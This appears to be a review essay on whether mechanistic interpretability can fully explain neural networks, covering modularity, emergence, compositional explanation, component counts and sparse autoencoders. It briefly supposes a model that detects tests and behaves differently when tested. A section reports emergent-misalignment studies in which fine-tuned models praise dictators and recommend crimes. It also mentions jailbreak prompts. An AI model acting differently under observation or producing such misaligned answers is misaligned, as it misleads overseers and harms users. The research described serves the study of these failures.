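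If this holds widely, it is encouraging for premise 4. The components would still interact, but one number might describe each interaction, much as the stiffness *K* does in the chain of atoms. Researchers could then correct for the interactions instead of ignoring them. But Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsity, so the sample can't show how common such simple rules are. When they pushed the signal far outside its normal range, the responses levelled off. In models where two neurons carried the signal, slightly weakening both at once had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of weakening each alone.

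Brakes and backups may well coexist. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten heads that retrieve earlier text from a Pythia model, one after another. Heads that suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it, as the brake explanation predicts, while the net contribution of backup heads grew. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) also describes compensation in an image model, where it depended on what the removed part had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

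### Skills built from other skills

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) drops the quanta model's assumption that skills are independent. It extends the parity problem so that several subtasks can be active at once, and the answer is then the parity of all their bits together. The experiment used 64 task bits and four simple subtasks, each with its own four bits, so the combined task required the parity of 16 bits.

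When the training examples included the simple subtasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined task. None of 40 networks trained on the combined task alone learned it, even after 2 billion examples. The likely reason is that there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that already computes the four small parities only has to combine four values. Simon similarly argued that complex systems evolve much faster if they can form from stable simpler ones.

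This kind of dependence doesn't by itself prevent researchers from studying the components separately. The part that does the combined task uses only four numbers from the parts below it. Someone who knows what those numbers mean can explain the last step without knowing how the network computed them, just as Simon's observer needs only the average temperature of the next room. But researchers would have to explain the simpler components first, and any error in those explanations would carry over into the explanations that build on them.

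A worse problem is that skills can share neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of subtasks, then tried to keep one family's combined skill while deleting the other's. They removed neurons, starting with those that mattered least to the skill they wanted, for as long as a little retraining could still restore that skill. The same retraining often partly restored the unwanted skill too. The overlap depended heavily on the random seed, and in some networks they could delete one skill and keep the other.

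They saw something similar in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. To make a smaller model that could still predict Python code, they removed the parts that seemed least relevant to Python and retrained the rest. Removing parts at random worked about as well. The model evidently had no clear division between Python neurons and other neurons, or at least none that their simple relevance score could detect.

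This is strong evidence against studying neurons one at a time, but weaker evidence against studying features or pieces of weight matrices that way, since each can involve thousands of neurons. Michaud and colleagues also found that training could reduce the overlap. When they trained further on the skill they wanted, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero, they could remove more neurons and could no longer recover the unwanted skill.

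### The same picture from different networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that ordinary training produces components that are hard to separate by any method. Their evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture by converting a pixel's position into its colour. The networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones to keep and mutate. One visitor's choices led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network with the same layout to draw that skull, and its picture matched the original almost perfectly.

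The bred network represents the skull's left-right symmetry early on and uses the same computation for both sides. Changing certain single weights opens the skull's mouth or makes one eye wink. In the trained network, the two halves match only in the last layer, and changing any single weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured* and *entangled*. It is fractured because the network stores one idea, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because things that ought to be independent affect each other. If large language models are like this, premise 4 is hard to defend. A researcher who had fully explained how a model adds in one context might have learned nothing about how it adds in another, and couldn't change either mechanism without side effects.

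The evidence that language models are like this is thin. Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-3, released in 2020, two versions of the same sum. In all three trials of each, it correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. It may have had separate mechanisms for adding stationery and animals, or one unreliable mechanism that received slightly different input when the words were about animals. Kumar and colleagues accept that such failures become subtle or vanish in larger models, but point out that the skull network also makes no visible errors.

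The comparison with the skull also has limits. The trained network had only one picture to learn, so training didn't reward a general representation of symmetry that it could reuse. A language model has to predict trillions of tokens with limited capacity, and using one mechanism in many contexts saves capacity. Kumar and colleagues checked whether the disorder came from looking at individual neurons. The trained network still seemed disordered when they looked at activations along other directions and when they made random changes to many weights at once. They didn't rule out that a method designed to find overlapping features would have found more order.

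### An attempt to measure decomposability

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, set out a pass-or-fail test for networks that sort inputs into categories. For each category, they look for a smaller network inside the original that can recognise it, then combine these smaller networks to classify inputs. To pass, the combination must disagree with the original on at most 10% of difficult inputs, defined as the fifth of inputs on which the original was closest to undecided. The test also requires that any two of the smaller networks share at most half of the neurons they use between them, and that each leave out at least 30% of the original.

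Only one of the four combinations of model and task passed. BERT, a language model, passed with 5.2% disagreement when it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, but failed with 21% when it sorted news stories into four. Two image models also failed on a standard set of small photographs. Lee and colleagues conclude that language models can be decomposed and image models mostly can't, but one pass and one failure don't support a general claim about language models.

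Each of BERT's smaller networks kept half of the model's neurons, and no two overlapped by more than 36%. Two halves chosen at random would overlap by about 33%. The smaller networks were therefore hardly more separate than random halves would be, although they did preserve the model's decisions.

The image models that failed Lee and colleagues' test may still be nearly decomposable into other components. The test required one component for each category, but a network that recognises cats and dogs probably uses the same components for fur and ears in both. Dividing it by category would split up those shared components.

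### Removing components in combination

Parameter decomposition already accounts for many of these problems. Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay the same when an adversary removes any combination of the parts labelled unimportant, rather than relying on single removals.

In the Paris example, the method can't label both sources unimportant, because the opponent would remove both and the answer would be wrong. It also can't overlook either input to XOR. If a decomposition fully met the requirement, researchers could explain the model's output on an input using only the important parts, without worrying about hidden effects from the rest. That would establish a large part of premise 4.

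Passing the test would not fully establish that components can be studied one at a time. Suppose the method labels one source of "Paris" important and another unimportant. The opponent may remove only unimportant parts, so the decomposition passes. Researchers learn that the first source is enough, but not that the second would take over if they deleted the first. This matters to anyone who wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, because they would be deleting the parts that the opponent must leave alone.

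The requirement also doesn't limit how strongly the important parts interact. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the roughly 205 parts that matter on an average token form about 21,000 pairs, compared with about 50 million pairs among all the parts in use. Researchers would have far fewer interactions to consider on any one token, but the effect of one part could still depend on another, as with the two inputs to XOR.

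So far, the method meets its own requirement only partly, and it is hard to tell whether this is because of a flaw in the method or a property of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, because otherwise it would have no separable parts to find. If a better version of the method withstood the opponent, that would be good evidence for their assumption. If every version failed, the network might not be modular, or people might not yet have found the right way to divide it.

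## Whether explained components add up to an explanation of the whole

Suppose researchers had a correct list of a network's components and a good explanation of each. According to premise 5, they could combine the explanations into one of the whole network. Critics often reply that a network's most important behaviour is emergent, so the combined explanation would leave it out.

### The emergence objection

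Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott make this objection in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Their argument has roughly three steps:

1. Large networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of components and countless weak, nonlinear connections between them.
2. Complex systems have emergent properties, which their components lack.
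3. Researchers should therefore study networks from the top down, starting with large-scale patterns, as meteorologists study the weather without tracing every molecule.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the size of models, and they recommend representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons. As further evidence, they point out that removing entire layers often changes a model's behaviour very little. They conclude that the organisation of the components matters more than the components themselves.

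The first step is plausible. Weak connections don't make a network easy to take apart, because a researcher can ignore any one of them but not all of them together. If a million connections each change a score by 0.001, their combined effect is about 1 if each is equally likely to raise or lower it, but 1,000 if they all change it in the same direction.

The second step is true of almost every machine. No single logic gate can add two large numbers, but an engineer can explain how a few dozen gates do it together. Sound in the chain of atoms joined by springs can be explained in the same way. So people can sometimes explain a property that the parts lack by describing the parts and their connections. The third step follows only if networks have a stronger kind of emergence than this.

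### Three meanings of "emergent"

A network's output can be deduced from its weights and input, because a computer does this every time it runs the model. This rules out the claim that would defeat premise 5 outright, that nobody could deduce the network's behaviour from its parts even in principle. Laughlin and Pines believe something like this about superconductors. The deduction does need the connections as well as the parts, since the same logic gates could add or subtract depending on the wiring. Premise 5 is therefore only reasonable if an explanation of the whole may include how the components connect.

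A second possibility is that people can deduce the network's behaviour only by running it, because no shorter calculation gives the same result. Explanations of the components could still be true and fit together, but they wouldn't let researchers predict exactly what the network will do on a new input, which was a large part of why they wanted those explanations.

Finally, "emergent" may just mean that the behaviour surprises someone who knows only the parts. Superconductivity was emergent in this sense for the decades when physicists knew the relevant laws but couldn't explain it. This kind of emergence doesn't make premise 5 false, only harder to satisfy, and it can disappear as people learn more. It still matters for safety, because researchers can't prevent a dangerous behaviour from appearing the first time if they can explain it only after it appears.

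Hendrycks and Hiscott don't say which of these meanings they intend, but they probably don't mean the strongest, because they mostly describe detailed explanation as intractable, not impossible. Their weather example also supports an intermediate position. Traditional forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into boxes instead of tracking molecules. They apply the laws of motion and heat to each box and calculate how neighbouring boxes affect one another. Anderson's objection to constructionism also allows explanations that start from well-chosen units above the lowest level.

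### Behaviour with no shortcut

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 online essay, develops the idea that researchers may have to run a system to learn what it will do. Its central concept is *computational irreducibility*, taken from a paper by ecologists. No simplified model of a computationally irreducible system can skip the intermediate steps. The Earth's orbit is different, because an astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through each day in between. The ecologists think many ecosystems are computationally irreducible, because species interact in complicated ways and keep creating new conditions for one another.

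The essay argues that very capable AI systems, interacting with their surroundings, will probably be irreducible too. It compares detailed interpretability to the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from the bottom up that, according to the essay, failed. These are only analogies, and researchers can record and change every number in a network, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. The essay predicts that this advantage will help only moderately.

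Even an irreducible computation can be fully explained in terms of its parts. A cryptographic hash function, for example, turns any text into a random-looking string of perhaps 256 bits. Programmers understand every step and how the steps fit together, but the designers intended that nobody could find the string without carrying out those steps. If a network learned such a function, researchers could explain it fully and still be unable to guess its output, though they could predict that it would have 256 bits and would always be the same for the same text. Irreducibility therefore limits what people can predict from an explanation, but it doesn't stop them from combining explanations of the parts into an explanation of the whole.

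Much of what a language model does can probably be predicted with less computation than the model itself uses. A far smaller model can often guess a large model's next token, and companies use this to make large models respond faster. Predicting a whole conversation is harder, because one different word early on can change everything after it.

According to the essay, simplified models can still predict some large-scale facts about irreducible systems. For example, biologists can explain why most sexually reproducing species have about as many males as females. The essay suggests that such predictions will probably be narrow, and that simple theories such as game theory might provide some for AI.

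A commenter replied that detailed study of a network's internals could also supply broad predictions about its behavior. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, without running it. But someone who found that it searches ahead and chooses moves that lead to winning positions could predict that it will usually win. Similarly, researchers might discover that a model checks whether it is being tested and behaves differently if it is. They could then predict that its test results would be misleading, even if they couldn't predict its exact words. The commenter considered this example unrealistically optimistic, but irreducibility, the need to run a system to find out exactly what it will do, doesn't rule it out.

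### Taking apart and putting back together

A related criticism is that explaining pieces of an AI system misses how it works as a whole. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* criticizes what it calls a "divide-and-conquer strategy", which means using separate tools to explain separate decisions. Liu used almost the same words for something different, splitting a network into modules.

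One example is CLIP, an image model that labelled an apple as a phone when someone stuck a note saying "phone" on it. A tool that highlights the important part of the picture would show that the note mattered, but not why the model relied on it instead of the apple. After researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, they could explain the mistake and predict that written labels would cause similar mistakes in other pictures.

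Kästner and Crook recommend mechanistic interpretability as the remedy. They want researchers to divide a network into working parts and then try *recomposition*, which means rebuilding the system from what they have learned. Chris Olah's group did this with a curve-detecting circuit in the image model InceptionV1. The circuit spans five layers and contains about 50,000 parameters. One researcher set the weights of a new network by hand, following the group's account of the circuit, and this network responded to test images much as the original did.

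Rebuilding a circuit by hand is a demanding test of an explanation, because the copy won't work if the explanation leaves out something essential. But this test covered only one circuit in InceptionV1, so it doesn't show that anyone could rebuild the rest of the network.

### An addition algorithm rebuilt from its parts

Researchers have come closest to explaining a whole network with one that does only one thing. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

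The network does this by turning numbers into angles. For some whole number *k*, the angle for the input *a* is 2π*ka*/113, so adding 113 to *a* makes *k* full turns and returns to the same place. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

This gives it the angle for a + b. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score that depends on

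cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

When *c* is correct, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so the cosine has its highest possible value, 1.

A single value of *k* would not clearly separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1, because 14 × 8 is 112, nearly one full turn of 113. The network therefore uses five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the other four, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five count equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the right answer totals 5. No single component reliably picks out the right answer, but a reader can follow how the five do it together because their scores are added.

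This explanation covers nearly everything the network does. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those scores with this sum, the network's loss on new problems fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Most of the unexplained 5% therefore seems to be noise that makes the answers slightly worse. Removing the five frequencies made the network no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. There are only 12,769 possible problems, so researchers could check them all.

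The network's ability also appeared suddenly. It first memorised the training examples, then began to solve new problems after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and this measure had improved steadily before the jump. Someone tracking the right components, rather than only accuracy on new problems, would not have been surprised. However, the researchers knew which components to track only because they had already worked out how the finished network did the task.

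A good explanation of one network may not fit another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings led networks to learn different circuits for the same task. Networks that multiply instead of adding seemed even harder to explain, because they appeared to use every frequency at once.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this apparent mess to how researchers had described the inputs. Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up the fifth power, which is 5. This is correct because 12 is 5 more than 7. When researchers described the numbers by their exponents, the computation did split into simple parts. The network again used only a few frequencies, and its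 algorithm was addition.

### How Claude decides to break a line

Explanations of language models tend to hold for a narrow range of inputs. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. These components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) got further with a task that Claude 3.5 Haiku does well, predicting where lines end in text wrapped to a fixed width. Michaud and colleagues had already found a group for line breaks by clustering gradients, which made this skill a candidate for a quantum. The task is harder than it looks because the model receives tokens without their character counts.

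Suppose the lines can hold 50 characters, and the current one has 42 and ends with "also called". If the next word is "tin", it fits, since the space and three letters bring the total to 46. If it is "aluminum", the total would be 51, so the model should start a new line. Gurnee and colleagues traced the decision through three stages:

- **Counting.** Attention heads in the first two layers combine the lengths of the tokens into a running count of characters. The model represents the count as a position on a curve that winds through about six dimensions.
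- **Comparing.** Other heads compare this count with the length of earlier lines, which the model represents on a similar curve. They rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line length. The match is therefore strongest when the line is nearly full.
- **Deciding.** Late in the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

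The model needs the curve to compare the count with the line length. An attention head compares two quantities by multiplying and adding. If the model stored both as plain numbers along one direction, the result would be proportional to their product, which grows with the count without peaking near the end of a line. Positions on a curve behave more like angles, so the result peaks when they line up.

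A single head still isn't enough to determine how many characters are left. One head responds almost identically when 5 or 17 are left, but other heads use different rotations, and the heads' summed outputs distinguish the two cases. As in modular addition, researchers need to study several components together to see what the computation achieves, but the components combine in a simple way.

Interventions support this account. Removing the directions that represent the count hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. When the researchers replaced the activations for 42 characters with average activations for other counts, they could change whether the model broke the line.

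They also used the explanation to find inputs that cause the model to make errors. Some of the counting heads attend to the previous line break, but in files that list changes to code they attend to "@@" instead. When the researchers put "@@" into ordinary prose, it drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one. They then tried 180 different pairs of characters. Most had only a moderate effect, but a few, mostly ones found in code, disrupted the prediction badly. The explanation therefore led researchers to an edge case, although Hendrycks and Hiscott worry that compressed explanations lose the edge cases where risks arise.

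It is harder to say how much of the behaviour the explanation covers. Gurnee and colleagues used only the flat boundary from the last stage to predict where lines should break, and achieved an AUC of 0.91. That means a random point where the line should break scored higher than a random point where it shouldn't 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors arose because the model can't always predict the next word. The researchers tested this on prose they had wrapped themselves, at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The AUC measures how well the boundary identifies correct breaks, not how well the whole account reproduces Claude's own predictions.

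The account doesn't explain how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines, what it does when the width changes, or how it handles words of more than one token. It also leaves most of the prediction of "aluminum" unexplained. Other mechanisms may also contribute to line breaking. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing a similar counting curve from one layer of a model had little effect on line breaking within the normal range of widths, but caused larger errors as the lines got longer. Explaining the curve alone would therefore not fully explain how that model breaks lines of ordinary length.

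### When narrow training changes a model broadly

Line breaking is a narrow skill with an obvious right answer. Safety researchers are more worried about changes in a model's general conduct, such as *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, meaning that they trained it further, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when people asked it about other subjects. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, this behaviour largely disappeared.

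This behaviour is emergent in the sense that it was unexpected, since the training examples contained only code. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for a cause inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer's wording was identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposedly speaking. Nadaf summarised this difference with four directions for each of four subjects, and found that the directions for different subjects overlapped far more than random ones would.

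In one experiment, Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Afterwards, none of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

These results seem to trace the whole change to a few directions, but removing those directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. Perhaps the model could no longer learn from those examples at all, in which case the experiment doesn't show that the broad change has its own component. Deleting the tendency from the weights after training didn't work. In one attempt, about 97% of the signal formed again in the space that Nadaf had cleared. These results all come from one model, and when Nadaf fine-tuned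 it on the two versions of the code, the insecure version didn't produce more misaligned answers than the educational one.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied individual attention heads in a smaller, 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fine-tuned one copy on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. In each copy, they replaced the outputs of five selected heads with what the original model would have produced. The share of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect.

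Five of the model's 576 heads account for about 40% of the misaligned answers in one copy and about 75% in the other two. Three of the five were the same in every copy. But the test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, and a substantial part of the misalignment remained. It also didn't show what the heads compute. Features from sparse autoencoders offer some clues. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning changed the activity of only 7–27% of features, and that a few of these accounted for most of the change. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and role play became more active, while features for refusal and empathy became less active.

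In all these studies, researchers explained the change after they knew about it. Nadaf came closest to a forecast, finding that the direction of the first training step predicted fairly well how far the model's preferences would later shift on each question, with a correlation of about 0.8. But this was mostly because preferences on some questions are easier to shift than on others, whatever the training data. Nobody has yet shown that studying a model's components could have revealed emergent misalignment before anyone knew about it.

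The case also gives some support to Hendrycks and Hiscott. They recommend looking for large-scale patterns, and a direction that represents what kind of person is speaking is such a pattern. Nadaf found it by comparing the model's overall responses, without first explaining any smaller parts.

### Interpretation as composition

These studies judged success in different ways, so it is hard to say whether they support premise 5. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose a common standard in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They start from the principle that the meaning of a whole follows from the meanings of its parts and how the parts fit together. In their framework, a network is a wiring diagram plus the function each box computes.

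One proposed requirement is that two kinds of explanation agree. A researcher can explain a component by its place in a diagram of the network or by what it does when the network runs. If someone labels a component "bracket counter" because it lies between a bracket detector and a bracket closer, the label is acceptable only if the component's output tracks the open brackets.

This isn't enough, because "a mathematical function" is a correct description of every component. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require each explanation to be detailed enough for someone to rebuild the component from it. Let *f* be the function that the component computes, and let *g* be the function that someone rebuilds using only the explanation. The requirement is

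d(f, g) ≤ ε,

where *d* measures how far the two functions differ on the inputs that matter to the researcher, and ε is the largest difference the researcher will accept. "Responds to quotation marks" would normally fail, because it doesn't specify how strongly the component responds or what it sends to the next one. In effect, this extends the test that Olah's group passed with the curve circuit to every component in a network.

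The paper states that rebuilding the components necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. That is true if every copy is exact, but small errors can grow as they pass through a network. Suppose each of *n* components in a chain has an error of up to ε, and each can multiply an error in its input by *K*. The final error can then be as large as

ε(1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1)).

With ten components and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.02 if *K* is one half, but 10.23 if *K* is 2. In practice, the transcoders that Bushnaq and colleagues trained on clean inputs did far worse once their errors could build up. Researchers who use this standard therefore also need either to know how each component responds to errors or to test the rebuilt network as a whole.

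The explanation of modular addition comes close to meeting the standard. The line-breaking study meets it for at most some of the steps, since it describes several heads in detail but not the components that predict the next word. The work on the five heads behind emergent misalignment doesn't meet it at all, because nobody has yet given an explanation that someone could use to rebuild those heads.

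Gauderis and colleagues haven't tried to meet the standard on a real network, and they don't prove that people can always meet it. They cite a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently splits into a manageable number of simple functions. But a network's multiplications and additions are already simple functions, and listing them explains very little. To get from simple pieces to understandable ones, Gauderis and colleagues rely on a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system.

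Among explanations that are accurate enough, they prefer the shortest. The length includes descriptions of every component and the wiring between them, plus the effort of relating the components to ideas people already have. Dividing a component into smaller ones makes each piece simpler but adds wiring, and with too much wiring nobody can understand how the pieces work together, even if each piece is explained correctly.

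Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work created by a needlessly fragmented description a "complexity tax". They first described Claude's character count with ten features, each active over a different range, such as 35 to 55 characters. If ten more features represented the line length, a researcher would have to examine 100 possible interactions in every attention head that compares the two quantities. Describing both quantities as positions on curves replaces those interactions with a single rotation per head. But the researchers had to find the curves themselves, and they expect this to be much harder for concepts that, unlike character count, have no obvious scale.

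## How many components there are and what it costs to read them

Premise 6 is that the components are few enough, or easy enough to read, for someone to finish the work. Nobody has a reliable count for a large model, and how much reading is enough depends on the goal. A researcher might want to explain everything a model can do, explain one output, or answer one question about the model, such as whether it behaves differently when it classifies its input as a likely test.

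Sparsity, meaning that only a few components matter for any one token, reduces the time needed to explain a single output but not the whole model. Suppose a model has a million components and a person needs an hour to understand each. If about 200 matter for any one token, as in the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, explaining one token takes 200 hours, or five working weeks, while explaining every component takes about 500 working years. If a larger model has ten million components but still uses only 200 per token, explaining them all takes about 5,000 working years, while one token still takes five weeks.

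According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the attribution graph for even a single prompt can have so many features and connections that researchers must prune or group them before anyone can understand it.

The work needed to answer one question about a model depends on the answer. If a model behaves differently when it is being tested, researchers might show this by finding a few components that detect tests and change its behaviour. If it doesn't, they have to rule out such a mechanism everywhere in the network, which could take almost as much work as explaining the whole network.

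### What scaling adds to the list

In the January 2026 essay on the quanta hypothesis, Michaud imagines a *disentangled model*, a much larger and sparser network that does the same computation as a real one but without superposition, so every component is separate. Explaining the real network completely would require reading the disentangled one.

Michaud considers three accounts of what happens to the disentangled model as the real network grows. Under the quanta hypothesis, it keeps its existing components and gains new ones, each used less often than the last. Scaling might instead mostly reorganise existing components, for example by replacing fifty rules about particular verbs with one general rule. Or it might add components that are constantly useful but too hard for a small network to learn, perhaps one that tracks what each character in a story knows.

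If scaling reorganises components, the list of components could get shorter, though researchers would have to start again with each new model. If scaling adds hard but common components, each new explanation covers many predictions, and researchers will find the new components active in almost any sample of text. The quanta hypothesis is the worst of the three accounts for anyone who hopes to study every component, because the list keeps growing and each new entry explains less than the one before.

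Scaling laws don't show which account is right. Yizhou Liu and colleagues proposed that larger models mainly reduce the interference between features that small models already have. If so, the list of components might hardly grow as models get larger.

### Once in a billion tokens

A component that helps with one token in a billion is useful about 1,000 times in a trillion tokens of training text. That may be often enough for a network to learn it, but researchers have only about a 1% chance of seeing it even once in a sample of 10 million tokens, and they would need about 20 billion tokens to collect 20 examples. Many of the features in Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet that stayed inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens may do nothing, but a useful feature this rare would almost always be inactive in that sample too.

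The simplest version of the quanta model gives a rough idea of how many components there could be. With α = 0.34, the original Chinchilla exponent, about 2 million components each help with at least one token in a billion. If a network needs 1,000 examples to learn a component, it will learn these 2 million from a trillion tokens. Training it on ten trillion tokens adds about 9 million more, which together help with only about 0.26% of predictions. At an hour per component, explaining the first 2 million takes about 1,000 working years, and explaining the rest takes another 4,600.

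Safety researchers can't ignore the rare components, because one of them might hold instructions for making a weapon. People could also deliberately use a component often even if it rarely helps with ordinary text, since someone who wants those instructions can ask for them every day.

### A terabyte and a paragraph

In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that nobody can explain a large model briefly enough for a person to grasp. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes. An explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory might be a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. If such a short explanation were possible, they suggest, engineers could probably make the model itself far smaller. They accept that researchers can summarise a model by its main features, but think summaries leave out edge cases. Much of a model's complexity handles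 cases that no simple rule covers, and the risks often lie in those cases.

Requiring an explanation of a large network to fit in one paragraph is unreasonably strict, since we don't expect that of chemistry either. But reading time soon limits longer explanations. At 250 words a minute, a full-time reader reads about 180 megabytes of text a year. An explanation one-hundredth the size of a terabyte of weights would still take about 56 years to read.

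Some parts of a model may need much less explanation than their size suggests. If a model stores a million facts in the same way, a researcher could explain the storage mechanism once and list the facts in a table for reference. The table would keep every edge case, and nobody would have to read all of it. This approach doesn't help with a million components that all work differently.

An explanation can also be useful without being complete enough to rebuild the model. Someone who knows that AlphaZero searches ahead can predict that it will usually win at chess, but can't write the program from that alone. Hendrycks and Hiscott's inference that a short explanation implies a small model therefore applies only when the explanation covers everything the model does. Their point about edge cases still applies to short, incomplete explanations, because knowing that AlphaZero searches ahead isn't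 enough to predict which unusual positions will make it blunder.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more hopeful about compression. They connect understanding with finding a shorter description, as when an equation and a starting position replace a long table of a pendulum's movements. Not every short description helps, since a zip file is no easier to understand than the original. But networks can handle new data only because they have learned regularities, and regularities make short descriptions possible.

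They propose a conjecture called the *principle of explanatory optimism*, that people can understand the algorithms that let networks generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable unless this conjecture is true. It doesn't cover cases where models memorise answers or rely on a jumble of faulty rules of thumb, which they acknowledge sometimes happens. It also doesn't limit how many algorithms there are. Explanatory optimism could therefore be true and premise 6 false, just as every book in a library can be clear even though the library is too big for anyone to read.

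### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

A partial list of components might still be useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then tested whether they helped detect prompts with a harmful purpose. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a comparison between classifiers built from autoencoder features and an ordinary *linear probe*, which learns a weighted sum of the model's activations from labelled examples.

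They trained the classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some test prompts used *jailbreaks* (tricks for getting a model to comply with a harmful request) that had not appeared in training. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as requests for synonyms of the words in a dangerous-sounding text. The team expected a classifier with only a few features to learn fewer coincidental patterns from the training data, and therefore to handle unfamiliar prompts better.

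The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier with a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. One with about 20 features did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

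The autoencoder did help the team notice that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well.

Later comparisons are mixed, partly because the results depend on what autoencoders are compared with. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. In one study, researchers tried to control which language a Llama model answered in. Their best score was 84.5 working directly with activations and 42.3 using autoencoder features, although the two scores came from different layers. Some studies of classification favour autoencoders, but the advantage shrinks against stronger baselines.

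Smith and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, or it may do so and the autoencoder failed to learn it. Either way, a researcher who already knows what to look for can train a probe without reading any components. The team therefore gave autoencoder research a lower priority, but kept autoencoders as a tool for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for.

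### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

By December 2025, the team had gone further and turned away from complete reverse-engineering. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues say that near-complete understanding still seems far out of reach. Autoencoders leave large errors that show no sign of disappearing, and self-repair makes it hard to learn what a component does by removing it. Models that are interpretable by design remain too expensive at the largest scale. Modern models also work through long conversations and use outside tools, so there is more to explain than a single prediction. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out success but want more researchers to start from a specific safety problem and try the simplest methods first.

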